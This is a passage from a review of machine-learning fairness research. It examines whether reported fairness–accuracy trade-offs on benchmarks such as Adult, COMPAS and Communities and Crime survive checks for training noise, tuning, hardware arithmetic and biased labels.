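*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied the variation that comes from the training data. For each of ten train-test splits, they drew 101 random resamples of the training rows, trained a model on each, and tested all of the models on the same people. Their main measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models agree about a person. If 90 of the 101 models predict a high income and 11 don't, self-consistency is 0.80. If the models are evenly divided, it is about 0.5, and the person's prediction depends on which of the models is used.

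With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. One forest had an error rate 9 points higher for non-white people than for white people, but the average difference across all the forests was 1 point. A researcher who trained only that forest would have reported a large disparity that mostly disappears on retraining.

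Cooper and colleagues conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, and they name Adult as one of two exceptions. The table shows the gap between men and women in positive predictions on Adult, in percentage points. The combined model takes a majority vote of its member models and makes no prediction when they disagree too much, which happened for at most 7% of men and 4% of women.

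| Model | Average over single models | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.3 ± 0.2 | 18.1 ± 0.1 |
| Decision tree | 20.3 ± 0.1 | 19.9 ± 0.1 |
| Random forest | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 19.0 ± 0.2 |

The gap on Adult is therefore not due to chance in a single training run. The standard deviations are for averages over 101 models, so individual models vary more than these figures indicate.

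The conclusion about the other benchmarks looks too strong. In the paper's tables, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its total error rate, so they must be shares of everyone in the group. The usual false positive rate is a share of people with negative labels, and the usual false negative rate is a share of people with positive labels. We converted the results for logistic regression on COMPAS to the usual rates and found that the model is far from equalized odds by the usual definition. The gap in false negative rates rises from 2.4 to about 16 points, and the gap in false positive rates rises from 2.1 to about 8.

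On Adult, the conversion changes which group has the higher false negative rate. The table for logistic regression gives rates of 12.2% for men and 5.5% for women. As a share of each group's high earners, the rates are about 39% for men and 49% for women.

Cooper and colleagues also report little evidence of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They base that conclusion on models without a fairness constraint, so we can't use it to estimate how much accuracy a constraint removes.

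### Fairness at no cost, after a larger search

Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, looked for networks that were fairer than an unconstrained network and at least as accurate. They argue that such networks might exist because a fairness penalty can reduce overfitting, and because many networks make the same number of errors but about different people, so some are fairer than others.

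They first trained unconstrained networks with 96 combinations of settings, such as layer sizes and learning rates, and kept the most accurate one on validation data. They then combined the same 96 settings with ten penalty weights for each of two fairness methods, adversarial training and a penalty on differences in positive predictions between intersecting groups, such as Black women born outside the US. This gave 960 networks per method, from which they chose the fairest one that matched the unconstrained network's validation accuracy.

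In a smaller search, they kept the unconstrained network's settings and varied only the penalty weight. These are the results on Adult's test set:

| Network | Networks tried | Accuracy | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 96 | 85.4% | 18.4 points |
| Adversarial, full search | 960 | 85.6% | 14.9 |
| Group penalty, full search | 960 | 85.4% | 16.8 |
| Adversarial, penalty weight only | 10 | 85.2% | 12.0 |
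| Group penalty, penalty weight only | 10 | 85.4% | 16.7 |

The unconstrained network was tuned over the same 96 settings, but with only one tenth as many training runs. With the smaller search, no network on Adult was both fairer than the unconstrained one and at least as accurate on the validation data, so Islam and colleagues relaxed the accuracy requirement to choose the last two networks in the table. The paper doesn't report an equal comparison, which would train 960 unconstrained networks, using ten seeds for each setting, and pick the fairest of those that were accurate enough.

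The adversarial network's lead of 0.2 points in accuracy is within sampling error. The 3.5-point reduction in the gap exceeds sampling error, since the standard error of each gap is about 0.6 points. The adversarial network was therefore fairer with no measurable loss of accuracy, although some of the improvement may come from the larger search.

However, this network was still far from parity, since it gave women positive predictions only 38% as often as men. The first reductions in a gap lower accuracy the least, so the result is compatible with accuracy losses of two to four points for networks that remove nearly the whole gap.

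### Comparing methods after undoing their constraints

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared 20 methods while controlling for tuning and starting models. Four were unconstrained boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these models with fairness methods such as exponentiated gradient and LFR, or used a fairness-constrained version of boosted trees. They trained each method with 50 random settings, for a total of 1,000 models per dataset.

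They used the five American Community Survey tasks, once with four racial groups and once with two, and a survey of medical spending. That gave 11 tests and 11,000 models in total. Fairness meant equalized odds, and the violation was the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Each test had five steps:

1. Train the 1,000 models.
2. For each model, choose a separate cut-off for every group to maximize accuracy on validation data, ignoring fairness. Cruz and Hardt call this unprocessing, because it undoes a fairness constraint.
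3. Keep the one model that is now the most accurate.
4. Adjust that model's group cut-offs again, this time to get the highest accuracy at each permitted violation, in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

In every test, the adjusted versions of this single model matched or beat all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals. More complicated methods had appeared better mainly because some started from better models and others were allowed some inequality, while researchers usually forced threshold adjustment to reach exact equality. Exact equality can require random decisions for some people, which lowers accuracy. Allowing a small amount of inequality can make those random decisions unnecessary.

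The chosen model always used boosted trees. On three of the five survey tasks with four racial groups, those trees had been part of a fairness method, and undoing the constraint made them the most accurate model available. Longer training may be one reason, since exponentiated gradient, a fairness method, took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

These results support *Retiring Adult*'s conjecture about threshold adjustment, at least for equalized odds. They don't cover demographic parity. Cruz and Hardt also acknowledge that theorists have constructed cases where it is not the best method. Hardt co-invented threshold adjustment for equalized odds, but the code and the results for every model are public.

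Adult was not among the datasets. The medical survey is the closest to Adult in size, with 15,675 people in its test set. Its confidence intervals were wide, so failing to find a better method there is weaker evidence that none exists. It would probably also be hard to separate methods with similar results by running the same experiment on Adult.

### Does the computer's arithmetic matter?

Even a finished model can give different predictions on different hardware, because computers round numbers differently. Zhang and Chu (2026) measured this effect in *Same Model, Different People* by keeping the model, people and cut-off fixed and changing only the arithmetic. Their data covered income and employment in California, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions.

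Changing the arithmetic had a tiny effect on ordinary models of tabular data. It never changed a decision made with logistic regression or boosted trees. The largest effect on a neural network came from the default arithmetic of an Apple graphics chip, which changed 31 of 75,763 decisions, 27 about men and four about women. If half of the people were men, these changes moved the gap between men and women by about 0.06 points. Across all the tabular models, changing the arithmetic moved each gap by at most 5% of the width of its sampling interval.

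Storing a model's weights with fewer digits, as companies do to save memory, had larger effects. It changed up to 1,601 decisions per model and dataset. For logistic regression and neural networks, it also changed whether a gap was within 5 points in 5 of 40 cases.

In one audit of a large language model, a low-precision version reduced the gap in positive predictions between men and women from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which turned a fail into a pass. But it also raised the share of positive predictions from 45% to 54%. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the cut-off to keep that share fixed, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again. In the main tests, low precision changed a pass-or-fail verdict only where the sampling interval already included the limit. Low precision is therefore a much smaller concern than sampling error for the experiments on Adult.

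### Which differences hold up

Defenders of the published trade-offs can reply that the largest differences survive all these checks. On Adult, the gap between men and women barely changes between training runs, and penalties that remove most of it lower accuracy by much more than sampling error can explain. We compared some of the reported differences with estimates of their noise:

| Comparison | Reported difference | Noise | Larger than noise? |
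|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex: accuracy with and without a parity penalty | 2.3 to 3.8 points | up to 1.2 points | yes |
| Adult, sex: accuracy of the two most accurate penalties | 0.4 points | up to 1.2 points | no |
| Adult, race: accuracy with and without a parity penalty | +0.6 to −2.3 points | up to 1.2 points | for two of five penalties |
| 2015 census table: R squared with and without an HGR limit | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.04 | yes |
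| Communities and Crime: R squared with and without a GeDI limit on race as a yes-no attribute | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.03 | yes |
| Communities and Crime: R squared of a constrained forest and constrained boosting | 0.02 | 0.03 | no |
| Census-Income (KDD): racial gap without a constraint | 1.4 points | 1.2 points | barely |

The noise figure for Adult, 1.2 points, is the unexplained difference between two unconstrained networks that Liu and colleagues trained with the same architecture. It is larger than the sampling error, so it is a cautious estimate of the noise. For Communities and Crime, the noise is an approximate 95% margin of error for an R squared of 0.6 when five folds together cover all the communities. The margin for a single fold of 400 communities would be about 0.06. For the other two rows, the noise is the largest standard deviation the papers report.

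Some differences between methods are larger than sampling error. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's AUC was 0.03 higher than that of the next-best penalty, while the 95% margin of error on a test set of 16,281 rows is about 0.01. Better tuning could still explain part of the difference.

ACSIncome is large enough that sampling error can't explain why threshold adjustment did so much better than LFR. But LFR's settings were taken from Adult, so the gap might be due to tuning.

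On Communities and Crime, the clearest difference between fairness methods is the lead of FBO and ITD over GDP*. At a fairness weight of 2, both scored better than GDP* in all five random splits. If two methods were equally good and the splits were independent, one or the other would win all five in about 1 in 16 comparisons. But the splits share many communities, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker than that.

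## Would the trade-off remain if the labels were correct?

If a dataset's labels are biased against a group, the predictions of a model that corrects the bias will differ from some of those labels, and researchers will count each difference as an error. Part of the accuracy that fair models lose in published tests could come from biased labels. This is unlikely to explain much of the loss on Adult, because most of the women recorded as earning $50,000 or less probably did, but it is harder to tell on Communities and Crime.

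### How a correct prediction becomes an error

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) point out in *Unlocking Fairness* that fairness research is inconsistent, because researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models but then use the same labels to judge those models.

Suppose a company has records of 100 job applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group is qualified, but past managers rejected 20 of the 50 qualified people in group B, and the data label those 20 as unqualified. An unconstrained model reproduces the recorded labels exactly. The other three models in the table satisfy demographic parity in different ways.

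| Model | Positive predictions in A and B | Accuracy, recorded labels | Accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 50 and 30 | 100% | 90% |
| Adds the 20 mislabeled people in B | 50 and 50 | 90% | 100% |
| Adds 20 unqualified people in B | 50 and 50 | 90% | 80% |
| Drops 20 qualified people in A | 30 and 30 | 90% | 80% |

All three constrained models lose ten points of accuracy against the recorded labels, but one gains ten against the true labels. If parity comes from extra positive predictions in group B, each one corrects an error if the person is qualified and adds an error if not, so true accuracy rises only if more than half go to qualified people. If 20 extra positive predictions went to people picked at random from the 70 in group B with negative labels, about six of those people would be qualified, and true accuracy would fall to 86%.

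Biased labels also distort fairness measures that use them. The unconstrained model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, but on the true labels its true positive rate is 100% in group A and 60% in group B.

### Simulated bias

Wick and colleagues tested the argument on simulated people whose true labels did not depend on their group. They changed some labels to one group's disadvantage, trained classifiers on the biased labels, and measured F1 against both the biased and the true labels. F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than an unconstrained one on the biased labels, but they scored higher on the true labels, by a margin that grew with the amount of bias.

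They repeated this on COMPAS, treating the recorded reoffending as the truth and adding label bias to it. When they first removed rows to give both groups the same rate of reoffending, the results were similar. When they kept the original difference, fairness lowered the score on the true labels at low levels of label bias and raised it only after they had added a lot.

The example with 200 applicants suggests why. If 40 people in group B are qualified instead of 50, and the data still label only 30 as qualified, parity adds at best ten correct predictions and ten wrong ones, so true accuracy doesn't change. With 35 qualified people, true accuracy falls. When parity comes from raising group B's rate, it can improve true accuracy only if label bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap, however good the model is.

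In a published review of the paper, one NeurIPS reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. The objection is a little harsh, since the features in COMPAS are real, but Wick and colleagues did choose both the bias and which labels counted as correct.

### A theory in which the labels are right

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume that the labels are correct and the features are biased. In their example, an exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well in a disadvantaged group. Half of each group is qualified. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average.

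The most accurate cut-off is 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these cut-offs, the exam fails 2.3% of qualified people in the first group and 6.7% in the second. Equal opportunity requires the same rate in both groups, and a cut-off of 2 for everyone achieves this. By our calculation, this change lowers accuracy in the disadvantaged group from 93.3% to 90.9%, because more unqualified people pass.

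Dutta and colleagues prove that "ideal" data always exist on which the fair cut-off is also the most accurate. In this example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group also average 0 in the ideal data, and a cut-off of 2 is then 97.7% accurate. The theorem shows that such data are mathematically possible, but not that they describe any real population. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that more than one set of ideal data can meet their conditions.

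Their other proposal, collecting more information, can help with real applicants. In the example, they add a second test on which qualified people in the disadvantaged group average 2 and unqualified people average 1. At the same rate of failing qualified people, accuracy in that group rises from 90.9% to 92.7%.

### Real students with two sets of labels

Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, describes a real dataset of 856 secondary school students, half of them girls, with two sets of labels. One set records whether each student passed a course. Lenders and Toon Calders treated these results as fair and collected the second, biased set by asking people to predict students' grades from short profiles. Some participants first saw information suggesting that boys do worse at school. Lenders derived pass-fail labels from the participants' rankings of the students.

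| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Actually passed | 84.3% | 80.8% |
| Labeled as passing by participants | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| Passed, but labeled as failing | 12.6% | 24.5% |
| Failed, but labeled as passing | 4.0% | 1.6% |

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used ten fairness methods to train neural networks on biased labels for these students. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the students' actual results. The methods with the best trade-offs on the biased labels tended to do worse on the actual results.

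This is the best evidence from real data for the argument, but a fairness method could become more accurate here just by predicting "pass" more often. Predicting that every student passes is right for 82.6% of them, while the participants' labels match the actual results for only 78.6%.

Lenders's own tests were less encouraging. Exponentiated gradient, which Defrance and colleagues also tested, and massaging both made the pass rates of boys and girls more equal, but they were less accurate on the actual results than a model with no fairness method. Massaging changes some training labels near the cut-off, from fail to pass for boys and from pass to fail for girls. It may have done badly because changing the girls' labels is nearly always wrong, since the table shows that 95% of the girls labeled as passing had actually passed. Changing the boys' labels is right more often than not, as 58%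 of those labeled as failing had actually passed.

In a 2026 test, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, added controlled amounts of bias to data on school students and on about 14,700 people taking online courses. They treated boys and men as the disadvantaged group and lowered their scores before applying the pass mark:

biased score = true score − β × half the range of scores + random noise

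If grades run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.2, a boy loses two points on average, so a boy with 11 may fall below the pass mark of 10.

Models trained on the biased data with eight fairness methods showed no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the original labels. But the methods performed very differently. On one online course, massaging, deleting the sex column, and adjusting predictions to satisfy equalized odds all looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. The method that did best on the original labels changed uncertain predictions in the disadvantaged group's favor, and it looked poor on the biased labels.

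Legast and colleagues chose the datasets for their comparison of fairness methods because men and women had nearly equal pass rates. They left out the original school data because its gap of 5.7 points was too large for their assumption that the groups are equal. The gap between men and women on Adult is more than three times that size.

### Missing people are a different problem

Even when its labels are correct, a dataset can be unrepresentative of the population. Legast and colleagues simulated this by removing successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other group. When the features were informative, models trained on these data remained accurate and fair on the full population unless the bias was extreme. However, the same models appeared unfair on a test set that was missing the same kinds of people. Massaging removed this apparent unfairness by making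 the predictions unfair to the advantaged group.

In the simulations by Wick and colleagues, two fairness methods, including reweighing, overcorrected in the same way. Reweighing gives training rows different weights so that both groups have the same share of positive labels. *How to be fair?* (2024) interprets those results differently, concluding that reweighing corrects for people missing from the data but not for biased labels. Reweighing worked well in Legast and colleagues' tests with missing people, which supports that view. The simulations by Wick and colleagues also included label bias, which may explain the disagreement.

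### Are Adult's labels wrong?

A dataset alone can't show whether its labels are biased. If only 30 people in group B had been qualified, the company's records would have looked the same, and the ten-point drop in accuracy under parity would have been real. Telling the two cases apart requires outside knowledge of how the labels were produced.

Adult's labels record the incomes people reported in a survey, not a manager's judgment of what they deserve. The perfect classifier described earlier reaches parity by contradicting the labels of 19.5% of women. True accuracy would rise only if more than half of those labels were wrong, which would mean the survey had mislabeled almost as many high-earning women as it labeled correctly. People do under-report income, but men do too, and errors on that scale seem very unlikely. Defrance and colleagues likewise write that the newer American Community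 Survey tasks have no label bias but do have other biases.

An accurately recorded income can still be the result of discrimination. If an employer pays a woman less than a man for the same work, the survey correctly records her lower pay. Someone could define the true label by what she would have earned in a fair labor market, and many more of Adult's labels might then be wrong. But Adult doesn't contain those fair-market earnings, so nobody can use the dataset to measure whether a fair model predicts them more accurately. The published accuracy losses are real losses in predicting what people earned in 1994.

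### Reported crime

The crime rates in Communities and Crime count only offenses that police recorded. Suppose two towns each have 10 violent crimes per 1,000 residents, but police record 8 in one and 5 in the other. A model that correctly predicts 10 for both has a larger squared error against the records than one that predicts 8 and 5. Wick and colleagues raise a similar problem with COMPAS, whose labels are correct only if no crime goes uncaught.

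How a parity constraint affects accuracy against true crime rates depends on the direction of the bias in the labels. Recorded crime is higher on average where more residents are Black, so the constraint lowers predictions for those communities relative to others. If the police record a larger share of crimes there, the constraint may bring predictions closer to the true rates. If residents there report a smaller share of the crimes they experience, the true gap is wider than the recorded one, and the constraint moves predictions further from the true rates. The dataset has no independent measure of crime, so it can't be used to determine which way the labels are biased.

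Correcting the labels of the remaining communities would not make up for the towns that Redmond excluded over disputed rape counts. Those towns are probably most of the 221 communities, about 10%, that are in the unscaled version but not in this one. Many of them were in the Midwest, so a model's accuracy and fairness there could differ from the published results.

### Why a benchmark curve doesn't price a decision

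Even with perfect labels, neither dataset would show what an employer, a bank or a police force would lose by applying a fairness constraint. Adult samples people from American households rather than applicants, and it doesn't record whether anyone did a job well or repaid a loan.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default. If a constraint lowers accuracy by two points, the bank makes 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. It gives up $20,000 if it refuses 20 people who would have repaid, but loses $100,000 if it lends to 20 people who default. The bank also has no repayment records for the people it refused, so it can't measure its accuracy on all applicants.

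In policing, a prediction can change the data used to check it. If a city sends more officers to an area because of a prediction, they may prevent some crimes there and record more of the others. Communities and Crime has data on whole communities at one point in time, so it can't show either effect.

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) argue that research on the trade-off rests on value judgments that researchers rarely state. Two of these are that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed and that strict mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness.

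### The case for shared tests

Researchers who keep using these datasets can reply that they are comparing algorithms, not advising banks. Le Quy and colleagues call testing on benchmark datasets a vital part of proposing a new method. Shared data let different teams try their methods on the same task. Testing algorithms was one purpose of Communities and Crime from the start. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the dataset includes many variables so that people can test algorithms that select or weight them.

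This is a good defense for comparisons of training time or of whether a method meets a demographic parity limit on held-out data, because wrong labels don't affect either. But they can affect which method looks most accurate, and on the student data the ranking tended to reverse. That is less of a worry on Adult, where the labels are probably mostly right, than on Communities and Crime.

Datasets with two sets of labels can't yet replace the usual ones. Defrance and colleagues describe them as rare and often small, and ran most of their benchmark on the American Community Survey tasks instead. If a fifth of the 856 students form the test set, the standard error of a model's measured accuracy is about three points, larger than most of the differences between methods on Adult.
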